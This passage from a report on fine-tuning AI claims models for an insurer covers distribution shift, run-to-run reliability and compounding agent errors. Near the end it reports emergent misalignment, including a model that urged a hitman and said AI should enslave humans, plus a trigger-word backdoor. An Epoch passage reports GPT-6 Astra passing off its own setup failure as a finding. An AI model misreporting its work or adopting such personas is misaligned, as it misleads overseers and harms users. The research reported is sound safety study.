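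Malformed output is easy to detect, and Preply's system automatically sends those cases to GPT-5.4. But a wrong, well-formed verdict goes directly to the learner, just as a wrong, well-formed denial would go to a claimant.

Having another model mark the answers can reduce test costs, but the marks may be biased. When Preply used GPT-5.5 to mark the written explanations, it accepted 99.1% of those by GPT-5.4 and only 93.9% of those by the fine-tuned model. After human reviewers went through the judgements, both systems scored about 95%, so the apparent gap was mostly due to GPT-5.5's bias towards a model from its own family. An insurer that used a model to mark another model's decisions would need people to check a good number of the marks before relying on them.

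### A second comparison with frontier models

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, found a similar advantage in relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked names and picks the relation between them from a fixed list, for example that a person founded a company. They fine-tuned five open-weight models with between 360 million and 3 billion parameters, in 30 configurations. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

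$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is high only if both of its components are high. Across seven general benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66, while the best fine-tuned model with under a billion parameters reached 0.83.

The large models were at some disadvantage because they received no worked examples and ran at their default reasoning effort, which for GPT-5.4 means no reasoning. The missing examples don't explain the gap, because a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model that also received none still scored 0.82. RoBERTa, a much older kind of model that only assigns labels, also reached 0.83 after training on each benchmark, so the advantage isn't limited to small language models that write out their answers. It seems to come from training on the task's own labels.

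A model probably learns some local conventions from those labels, such as which words annotators include in a quotation or which of two similar labels they prefer. This is consistent with the results at Preply, where the fine-tuned model beat GPT-5.6 Sol in recall by 5 points when only the concept had to match and by 9 points on the strictest criterion. An insurer has many conventions of its own that are worth learning, but another company's will differ, and the insurer's own may change after a merger.

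The fine-tuned model's lead also depends on which general model it is compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on Preply's task was 13 points higher than GPT-5.4's with no fine-tuning by Preply, so a stronger general model might well close the rest of the gap. Both studies trained each configuration only once, so differences of a point or two are meaningless, but the main gaps are much larger.

Two of the 30 fine-tuned configurations failed badly under the standard test, even though they had gone through the same training procedure as the successful models. One 3-billion-parameter model scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning where the label should have been, and another scored 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong dataset.

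Small changes to the prompt could also sharply lower a model's scores. The models with under a billion parameters averaged 0.78 when every prompt, in training and in testing, included two worked examples. When Christou and Tsoumakas removed the examples from the test prompts, the same models averaged 0.37, compared with 0.65 for models that had never seen any examples. If an engineer shortens the claims model's prompt to save money after testing, the earlier results are no longer a reliable guide to how the model will perform.

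### Why fitting a sample guarantees nothing about other inputs

Both studies drew their test examples from much the same sources as their training examples. Such a test shows whether a model has learned something beyond the individual examples, but not whether it will be accurate on inputs from a different source. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026), fine-tuning raised five small models' accuracy by 5.6 to 26.9 points on 108 held-out multiple-choice questions, so the smallest gain amounts to six questions. The held-out questions were also similar to the training questions, because the whole benchmark of 1,085 questions was built from 158 question stems.

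The difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. Let $P$ stand for the mix of claims in the insurer's archive and $Q$ for next year's mix. A test on archived claims estimates

$$e_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's decision on claim $x$ and $y$ is the right one. With enough test claims, the estimate can be as precise as anyone likes. But the insurer will pay for $e_Q$, the same quantity under next year's mix. Training adjusts the model's behaviour on claims that occur in $P$ and places no direct constraint on its behaviour anywhere else. Two models could agree on every claim in the archive, have exactly the same loss and disagree on every claim of a new kind.

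If a share $\alpha$ of next year's claims is of a kind missing from the archive, and the rest are like the old ones, then

$$e_Q = (1-\alpha)\,e_P + \alpha\,e_{\text{new}}$$

The archive gives no information about $e_{\text{new}}$, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. With $e_P$ at 2% and 5% of claims new, the overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%. This whole range is below the 10% break-even rate for 50-dollar errors and above the break-even rate for 20,000-dollar errors, so $e_{\text{new}}$ doesn't affect the decision in either case. It can change the decision for errors that cost between about 75 and 260 dollars.

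Real models can usually apply some of what they learned to new cases, since hail damage to a roof has a lot in common with storm damage. But they may also have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the archive without being the reason it is right. Suppose one office handled most of the insurer's fraud cases and its staff typed dates in an unusual format. A model could learn to deny claims with that date format and still do well on every test from the same archive. It would then deny honest claims once another office adopted the format.

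CoNLL04, one of the benchmarks in Christou and Tsoumakas' study, contains a shortcut like this. The types of the two names, such as person and organisation, determine the relation between them, so a lookup table that uses only these types scores 100%. The fine-tuned models scored over 99%, but that score doesn't show whether they would recognise the relation in a text where the types don't determine it.

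Rare cases cause trouble even if the archive contains them. The loss is an average, so if ten of 30,000 claims are of an unusual type, a model can get all ten wrong with almost no penalty. In Preply's uncleaned training data, the present perfect continuous appeared 187 times among nearly 84,000 records. On the second test set, the model trained on that data found 21% of the annotations for the nine rarest concepts and 41% of all annotations. With reviewed labels and extra examples, these figures rose to 67% and 81%. Rebalancing therefore helps a great deal, but it doesn't remove the difference, and it works only for rare types that somebody has thought of.

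The insurer can roughly estimate $e_{\text{new}}$ by excluding a whole region, year or product from the training data, then testing the model on it. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) applies this method to a fine-tuned RoBERTa model that distinguishes machine-written from human text. In each of ten rounds, the model was trained on nine kinds of text and tested on the tenth, and every time it scored well below its ordinary level. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but performance on an unseen one was still far below usual. The study concludes that more data alone won't solve the problem, because no training set can cover everything a detector will be used on.

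Another approach is to reweight the test. If farm claims will double next year, the insurer can count each farm claim in the test twice. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that established adjustments correct only for the observable part of a shift. An insurer can observe the type of property and the amount, but not that claimants have started to copy their letters from a website, or that a new loss assessor leaves out details the old one always included. Lin and colleagues instead calculate how bad performance could become for a given strength of the unobserved factors. The insurer would still have to guess that strength, but it could see how much its decision depends on the guess.

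### Fine-tuned models in new settings

Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospitals. Scans of cancer patients often reveal something unrelated that needs attention, such as a swollen aorta. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports* (Barlow, Chicklore and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to find mentions of these problems in written reports on lung cancer patients. The researchers trained it on 1,999 reports from one London centre, then tested it on 250 more from the same centre and 460 from the Royal Free Hospital, also in London.

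| Measure | Same centre | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for whether a report contains such a finding | 0.917 | 0.79 |
| Share of reports classified wrongly | 8% | 21% |
| F1 for extracting the right sentences | 0.754 | 0.522 |
| Share of the relevant sentences found | 72% | 47% |

The language, disease, type of scan and city were the same, but the reports differed in style. Doctors at the first centre put the most important findings first, while those at the Royal Free worked down the body from head to legs. Royal Free reports were about 40% longer, and 62% of them contained a relevant finding, compared with 42% at the first centre. These differences more than doubled the error rate, mainly through false alarms. Barlow and colleagues note that a hospital could lose the same accuracy without moving the model, by changing its reporting protocol. The equivalent for an insurer would be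 redesigning its claim form.

The sentence scores somewhat overstate the problem, because an answer is marked wrong if the model omits an introductory phrase or finds only one of two references to the same kidney nodule. Preply's model had a similar problem on 200 sentences that GPT-5.5 wrote across 15 subject areas. Its F1 score for exact words dropped from 88% to 63%, while its score for naming the right concepts rose slightly. GPT-5.5 had followed different rules about where a quotation should start and end, so the drop probably reflects the labels more than the model. It makes sense to check the individual errors before blaming a model for a bad result on outside data. But differences in quotation length don't explain the poor report-level figures in the hospital study, which were based only on whether the report contained a finding.

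*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies, two of which fine-tuned models to diagnose dementia from brain scans. On their home dataset, the models were 94% and 97% accurate. The first model's accuracy fell by about 7 points on one outside dataset and 5 on another. The second model also predicted patients' scores on a standard test of memory and thinking. Its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between patients in the home dataset but only 25% in an outside one, too little to be of much use. The first model's home accuracy may be inflated, because the researchers used the test set to choose the best version of the model. Adiniaev and colleagues add that older image classifiers lose a comparable amount of accuracy on outside data, so the problem isn't limited to language models.

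Few developers test a model on data from a place, period or population that supplied none of its training data. *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, an editorial by Sufi and Mahmoud (2026), cites a review in which only 7% of studies of medical text summarisation reported any such test, known as external validation. An insurer that buys a model based on published accuracy figures is therefore most likely relying on results from the developer's own data.

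Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make models worse on unfamiliar inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares small Qwen3 models before and after fine-tuning, on questions that differ from the training data. Fine-tuning raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on these questions from 57.5% to 64.2% and left the 4-billion-parameter model's at about 80%. On one set of bank customers' requests with many possible categories, the larger model's accuracy went from 55.4% to 56.3%. Because the larger model gained almost nothing on unfamiliar questions, an insurer can't assume that an improvement on its own test claims will carry over to new ones.

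Language models can be sensitive to how an instruction is worded, even if the meaning stays the same, and fine-tuning often does protect against this kind of variation. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, had models judge whether a passage answers a search query, under ten differently worded instructions, and measured how much their scores varied. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. Fine-tuning with a single instruction, which was not among the ten, reduced the standard deviation of its scores by about 70%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model by more than half.

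The 8-billion-parameter model was already fairly stable, and fine-tuning had no reliable effect on its sensitivity. One training instruction appeared to reduce the variation and a longer one appeared to increase it, but only the difference between the two was statistically solid. In a second task, Choi found that sensitivity seemed to rise after fine-tuning if the model wrote out its answer, but not if the software compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. The insurer should therefore test its model using the same method of reading decisions as in production. Robustness to instructions is only a modest benefit for a claims model, though, because the insurer can keep its own instruction fixed but can't control what claimants write.

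### When one claim in twenty is unfamiliar

Suppose that 95% of next year's claims resemble the archive and the model gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 5% are unfamiliar and it gets 30% of those wrong. The second figure is an assumption, somewhat worse than the 21% at the Royal Free. The overall error rate is then

$$0.95\times 2\% + 0.05\times 30\% = 1.9\% + 1.5\% = 3.4\%$$

In 100,000 claims, that comes to 3,400 errors instead of the 2,000 the insurer expected. The 5,000 unfamiliar claims account for 1,500 of those errors, or 44%.

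An insurer that tracks only the overall error rate might see it rise from 2% to 3.4% and change nothing. But the break-even rule sets very different thresholds for the two groups. Reviewing a familiar claim still pays only if an error costs more than 250 dollars, while for an unfamiliar claim the threshold is about 17 dollars. Even windscreen claims, which the insurer would normally be right to leave alone, are worth checking if they are unfamiliar. If all 5,000 unfamiliar claims were for windscreens, reviewing them would cost 20,000 dollars and prevent 60,000 dollars of losses.

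To do this, the insurer has to recognise unfamiliar claims when they arrive. Some are easy to identify because they involve a new product, a new region or a form that didn't exist when the model was trained, and a simple rule can send those to an adjuster. Others look ordinary, and an audit will reveal them only if the auditors sort the errors by type. In a random sample of 1,000 claims, they would expect 19 errors among 950 familiar claims and 15 among 50 unfamiliar ones. That difference is easy to miss if they look only at the total of 34 errors.

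The share of unfamiliar inputs also tends to grow over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. Prompts had changed more when the gap between the older model's training and the test was longer, and the older model did worse than the newer one more often. If unfamiliar claims rose from 5% to 20% of the total and the two error rates stayed the same, the insurer's overall error rate would reach 7.6%.

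### Retraining and its upkeep

The obvious remedy is to collect unfamiliar claims, have adjusters decide them correctly, and retrain the model on them. This works for the kinds of claim that have already turned up, but it must be repeated as new kinds appear, so fine-tuning is no longer a one-time purchase.

*Your Fine-Tuned Model Is Tech Debt* (Bjornn, 2026), a talk by a data scientist at the car-finance company Lease End, describes how large that job can be. Lease End had fine-tuned a model to sort customers' text messages into six categories, such as whether someone wanted a call now or later. The task seemed ideal for a small specialised model, and the application that used it brought in 12 million dollars within a year. But when a customer replied "Sounds good" to an appointment on Thursday, the system responded that it was calling immediately. It did the same to a customer who had only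 written "Hi, good morning".

Fixing a mistake like this took about a week, of which training took an hour. The team spent the rest finding examples, generating more, checking the labels by hand and testing the result. Often the new version brought back an older mistake and they had to start again. Because repairs took so long, the team left less serious faults unfixed until the next round of training. Lease End eventually replaced the fine-tuned model with a larger one that follows written instructions. Each message now costs more, but Bjornn reports better accuracy, a lower total cost and repairs in under an hour. The talk gives no accuracy figures, and this is one company's experience.

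Tasks differ in how much upkeep they need. English grammar hardly changes from year to year, so Preply can expect its model to stay accurate for some time, although its planned expansion from 34 concepts to more than 300 will presumably require retraining. Lease End's customers could phrase a request in many ways. An insurer is in between, because its policies change at renewal and weather brings new kinds of damage without notice.

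Careless retraining can also make a model much worse. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the vendor Fastino Labs that uses a large model to automate retraining. On the paper's own benchmark of artificial production records, simply retraining on the logged data reduced performance by up to 43 points. The system mixes corrected failures with examples that look similar but need a different answer, and adds some of the old training data so that the model keeps what it had learned. It accepts the new version only if at most two previously correct answers in a separate test set have become wrong. With these precautions, performance improved or held steady in all seven scenarios.

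If such tools work as well on real records, they would answer much of Bjornn's objection. But the limit of two new errors is loose, because two new errors in a test set of 1,000 claims is 0.2%, eight times the break-even rate for $20,000 errors. Every retrained version is also a different model, so the insurer has to repeat its earlier tests, including those on whole regions or years left out of training.

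Meanwhile, the old version keeps deciding claims. If a repair takes a week, as it did at Lease End, the model will process about 1,900 claims in that time. Nearly 100 will be unfamiliar, and it will get about 29 of those wrong. If each error costs 50 dollars, the insurer loses around 1,400 dollars and can reasonably wait for the new version. If each error costs 20,000 dollars, the insurer loses nearly 580,000 dollars, so adjusters should take over that type of claim as soon as someone notices the problem.

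## Checking repeated runs and long chains of steps

Even a test on the right mix of claims gives an insurer only an average error rate, and two models with the same rate can need very different supervision. Suppose two claims models each get 2% of test claims wrong. One always fails on the same claims, most of which involve a lodger. The other can get any claim wrong, but usually gets it right on a second attempt. The insurer can make the first model safer by sending claims that involve lodgers to an adjuster. That kind of rule wouldn't help with the second model, but running it three times and taking the majority decision would cut its error rate to about 0.1%, provided the errors are independent. The average error rate also doesn't show whether rewording a letter would change the decision, or whether the model's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

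### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where good average performance isn't enough. They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether a system does the same thing when run again under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change a little, such as when a tool times out or a user rephrases a request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety, as they use the word, is whether the harm stays limited when the system fails. They leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it with the rest would hide rare disasters.

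To measure the consistency of outcomes, they run each of $T$ tasks several times and write $\hat p_t$ for the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. Outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

A task contributes 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. Two models that each decide three claims five times could score as follows.

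| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 5 right | 4 of 5 right | 0 of 5 right | 60% | 0.79 |
| Model B | 3 of 5 right | 3 of 5 right | 3 of 5 right | 60% | 0.04 |

Model A gets full marks for claim 3, which it always decides wrongly, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and is closer to claims work than GAIA is. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off random sampling, so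 any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. Consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation there for every model, which probably matters to an insurer.

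Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. Small models may also score well partly because a model that is too weak for a task fails it every time, which earns a score of 1 for consistency.

Tests with more runs show which tasks a model completes inconsistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, ran each task 20 times per model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs and completed 47% of the tasks all 20 times. On the remaining tasks, it succeeded in only about one run in five. Four models succeeded in a larger share of runs than GPT-6 Astra, but only Claude Opus 5 completed more tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% all 20 times, so its result on most tasks varied from run to run.

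Vendors can quote very different figures for the same model, depending on whether they count one success in several attempts or require every attempt to succeed. On 17 scientific coding tasks, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 96.5% chance that Claude Opus 5 succeeds at least once in three attempts, and a 77.1% chance that it succeeds all three times. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that of 24 tasks completed at least once in repeated runs, only 12 were completed every time. An insurer, for example, shouldn't buy a model based on its best result in three attempts, because each claimant gets only one run.

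Inconsistency doesn't change the break-even rule, which uses only the average error rate. But it means two neighbours with identical hail damage may get different decisions, which the insurer would find hard to defend.

### How errors compound

A claims model that reads a file and answers "approve" or "deny" takes one step. An insurer may want an agent that also finds the policy, checks the exclusions, requests an estimate, calculates the payment and sends it. If each step succeeds with probability $s$ and a single mistake spoils the result, the chance of completing all $n$ steps correctly is $s^n$.

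| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time mishandles 18% of claims that take 20 steps. That is above the 10% break-even rate even for 50-dollar errors, so an insurer that could safely leave the one-step model unsupervised on windscreen claims would have to review the agent's work. If errors cost 20,000 dollars, the agent could be left unsupervised only if each step failed no more than about once in 80,000 times.

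The formula assumes the steps are independent, meaning that a step is just as likely to succeed whatever happened in the others. In practice, some claims are harder than others, and failures cluster. Suppose the agent fails at every step on 1% of claims and never fails on the rest. Each step still has a 1% error rate, but 99% of claims are processed without error, however long the chain. At the other extreme, no claim has more than one error, so 20 steps produce errors in 20% of claims. The true success rate for 20 steps therefore lies between 80% and 99%, with the independent case near the bottom. This range only holds if the 1% was measured inside the full chain. A step that fails 1% of the time on a short, clean file may fail more often when the file is long and messy.

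If a check after each step catches 80% of errors and the agent then redoes the step correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and 96% of claims get through 20 steps without an error. A single check at the end that catches 80% of the spoiled claims also achieves 96%. If an adjuster charges 4 dollars per check, checking every step costs 80 dollars per claim, while checking once at the end costs 4 dollars.

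Intermediate checks make sense when they find mistakes that a final check would miss, or when a step is hard to undo. A wrong policy number is much easier to spot just after the agent looks it up than in a finished decision letter. It is also better to check a payment before it goes out than to try to recover it later. Ordinary software can do some of these checks at almost no cost, for example by confirming that the policy exists and that the payment is within its limit.

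A second copy of the model is a less dependable checker than its error rate suggests, because both copies can make the same mistake. If both misread the same policy clause, the second will approve the first one's error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents using the same model strongly tended to fail together. Two copies that each err on 2% of claims will therefore probably both be wrong on more than the 0.04% expected if their errors were independent.

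### Twenty edits to the same document

The file for a house fire claim can collect estimates, invoices and corrections for months. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well 19 general models maintain documents over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to music notation.

The researchers used edits that a second instruction can reverse, so nobody had to write a correct answer for every edit. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. Software written for each domain compares the two versions by content, so changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing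 it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. Each test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 steps, with no human correction.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, at 80.9%. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, while the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98%. Scores after two steps predicted final scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% at that point but finished at 48% and 64%.

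Most of the damage came from sudden failures, with round trips that lost at least 10 points accounting for about 80% of the total loss. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had a failure of this size in the first round trip, and 55% had one by the tenth. If every round trip had carried the same independent 14% risk, 78% of runs would have had one by then, so the independence formula is too pessimistic here. An insurer that spot-checked a few edits could still easily see only perfect ones. The strongest models also tended to alter content instead of deleting it, and a changed figure in a claim file is harder to notice than a missing page.

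Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 steps, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000. All four models tested with basic tools for reading and writing files and running code scored slightly to moderately lower than they did without them.

The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It summarises the loss as roughly 19 to 34% over 20 steps for strong models, and under 1% on average for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of delegation with little human checking, not a measure of task completion or user satisfaction. The simple tools in the experiment don't represent commercial systems built for a particular workflow, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised software. *Further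 Notes* also rejects the conclusion that AI has no practical value at work.

These are fair limits. Half of the 20 steps also only undo the previous one, which people seldom ask for in real work. But the clarification applies mainly to systems that include checks, and an insurer that lets a model update claim files without checks is close to the situation in the experiment.

### Whole projects

More recent tests measure whether an AI agent can complete a whole piece of work that a client or employer would accept. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

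The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model it is named after had reached 41.3% by November 2026, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. At this rate, any statement about what agents can't do will soon be out of date. But a client who accepted everything from the best of these agents would still get substandard work on nearly six projects in ten.

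The index also provides some evidence against the simple argument that the chances of failure compound with every extra hour of work. In the Center for AI Safety's results, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that take people longer. The kind of work seems to matter more, since agents finish some long coding jobs in minutes but can't transcribe music that a professional would write down quickly. The agents' setup also included a separate critic agent that inspected each result and sent it back for revision, which the Center found improved the work.

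Automated checking did much worse as a final judge. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where its verdicts matched the human ones overall. But it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, though the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file. The same kind of mismatch could fool an insurer whose checker reads only the decision letter and not the policy and photographs behind it.

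The research group Epoch AI tests models on its employees' tasks and holds them to the standard it expects of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure, because someone still has to find and fix the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who checked the raw output before the analysis began would have caught this. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

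Epoch removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Defenders of narrow delegation would more or less predict this, since a model that fails at the whole job can still be good enough for one task within it.

### What carries over to fine-tuned models

All of these results come from general models, so they don't show how reliable an insurer's own fine-tuned model is. The arithmetic of long chains applies to any system, and so do the small hardware effects that make repeated runs differ. For a model that only chooses between "approve" and "deny", though, those hardware effects should matter only when the two are almost equally likely.

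Some evidence favors fine-tuning. Small models were often consistent, and reliability improved more on the structured customer-service tasks than on the open-ended ones. Laban and colleagues note that models do best in domains where software can verify the answers, which also makes those domains easier to train on. If that explains the Python result, enough training with a good automatic check might produce a similar result for claim files. Nobody appears to have tested this by running fine-tuned models on DELEGATE-52 or on the full set of tests that Rabanser and colleagues used.

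A few researchers have measured fine-tuned models over repeated runs. In *WRIT*, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) trained small models on 2,000 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, then ran each model four times on each of 164 new tasks. The best model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 68% of attempts, more than GPT-5.1 without reasoning, but it succeeded all four times on only 46% of the tasks. The same base model trained on the best competing dataset scored 56% and 34%, so better training data improved both accuracy and reliability. These figures compare two training sets, so they don't show whether fine-tuning made the model more consistent.

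Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compared models before and after training, with eight runs on each of eight test tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, progress on the tasks varied 7 to 28% less in three settings and 18% more in a fourth. Reinforcement fine-tuning with a reward for consistency reduced the variation in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, it reinforced a failure on one task, where average progress fell from 37.5% to 12.5%. Eight tasks are too few to settle much. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of 1,140 runs by six models, lists the effects of fine-tuning as a question for future work.

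An insurer can fill part of this gap itself by running each test claim five times. Adjusters need to work out the right decision for each claim only once, so the extra runs add little work. If a claim comes out wrong all five times, the model has probably learned something false, and the insurer should look for other claims like it. If the decision changes from run to run, the insurer can try a majority vote or give that kind of claim to an adjuster.

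## Checking what else the training changed

Every test so far uses claims, so none would show whether fine-tuning has changed how the model behaves on other tasks. The weights that training adjusts also affect how the model answers a customer's question, summarises a letter or responds to a request it should refuse. If the insurer's software accepts only "approve" or "deny", most such changes will never affect anyone. They matter much more if the same model also drafts denial letters or chats with claimants.

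### Loss of refusals

Developers train general models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. At an insurer, an employee might ask the model to invent a policy exclusion that justifies a denial, or a claimant might want help backdating an invoice. The training loss for the claims task does nothing to preserve the model's refusals. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of problem to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

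In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer meant no harm and the training data was harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in standard dense models.

Newer results suggest that careful training does little damage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets chosen because they cause misbehaviour. The average refusal rate fell in only four models, by at most 6.3 percentage points, and rose slightly in three. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts but good answers. Models trained on these counterparts barely changed on the benchmark, half of which concerns dangerous, abusive or similarly harmful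 content. But each run made a single pass over the data at a fairly low learning rate, so an insurer that uses more passes or a higher rate can't count on the same result.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also make a model behave harmfully on many unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues came across it while training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In each task, a user asked for ordinary programming help and the answer was code with an unmentioned security hole.

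The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user wrote that she'd had enough of her husband, it suggested a hitman. When a user asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it said AI should enslave humans. Across eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

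These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the team picked the eight questions after seeing the answers, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues trained several other models to narrow down the cause. They found no similar misbehaviour in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code where the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code model still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, so an insurer that tests only whether its model refuses them could miss emergent misalignment.

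The form of a question matters too. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to reply in the style of code, a format that resembled its training data. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. A claims model might seem harmless in an ordinary chat but behave differently when the same question appears in a claim form.

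### Why a narrow lesson spreads

During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. One explanation is that training on bad code strengthens the model's existing representation of a malicious character, which then affects its answers on every subject. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature in such models. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

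Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the data matters most. Someone who slips a security hole into a beginner's program appears to mean harm, while someone who writes the same code for a security class doesn't. This fits well with the persona account, since intent is evidence about character.

Other researchers have examined the training process. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally increased as the model's loss on the narrow data fell. They trained models on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, but no schedule produced a model that had learned the task equally well and was clearly better behaved. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute most of the misalignment to training that continues after the model has mastered the task.

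Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing its content cut the effect by about half on average. They reject the persona account partly because the answers of a model merely instructed to act evil do not become less harmful with distance.

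An insurer can use Li and colleagues' result to decide what to test without settling this dispute. If they are right, any side effects will be strongest in work that resembles claims handling, such as answering complaints or explaining what a policy covers, and questions about ruling the world would be a poor test.

### Removing the persona during training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested the persona account by intervening on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the differences in the model's internal activity reflected only the speaker's supposed character. A few directions out of 5,120 captured most of what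 these differences had in common across four subjects, including medicine and code.

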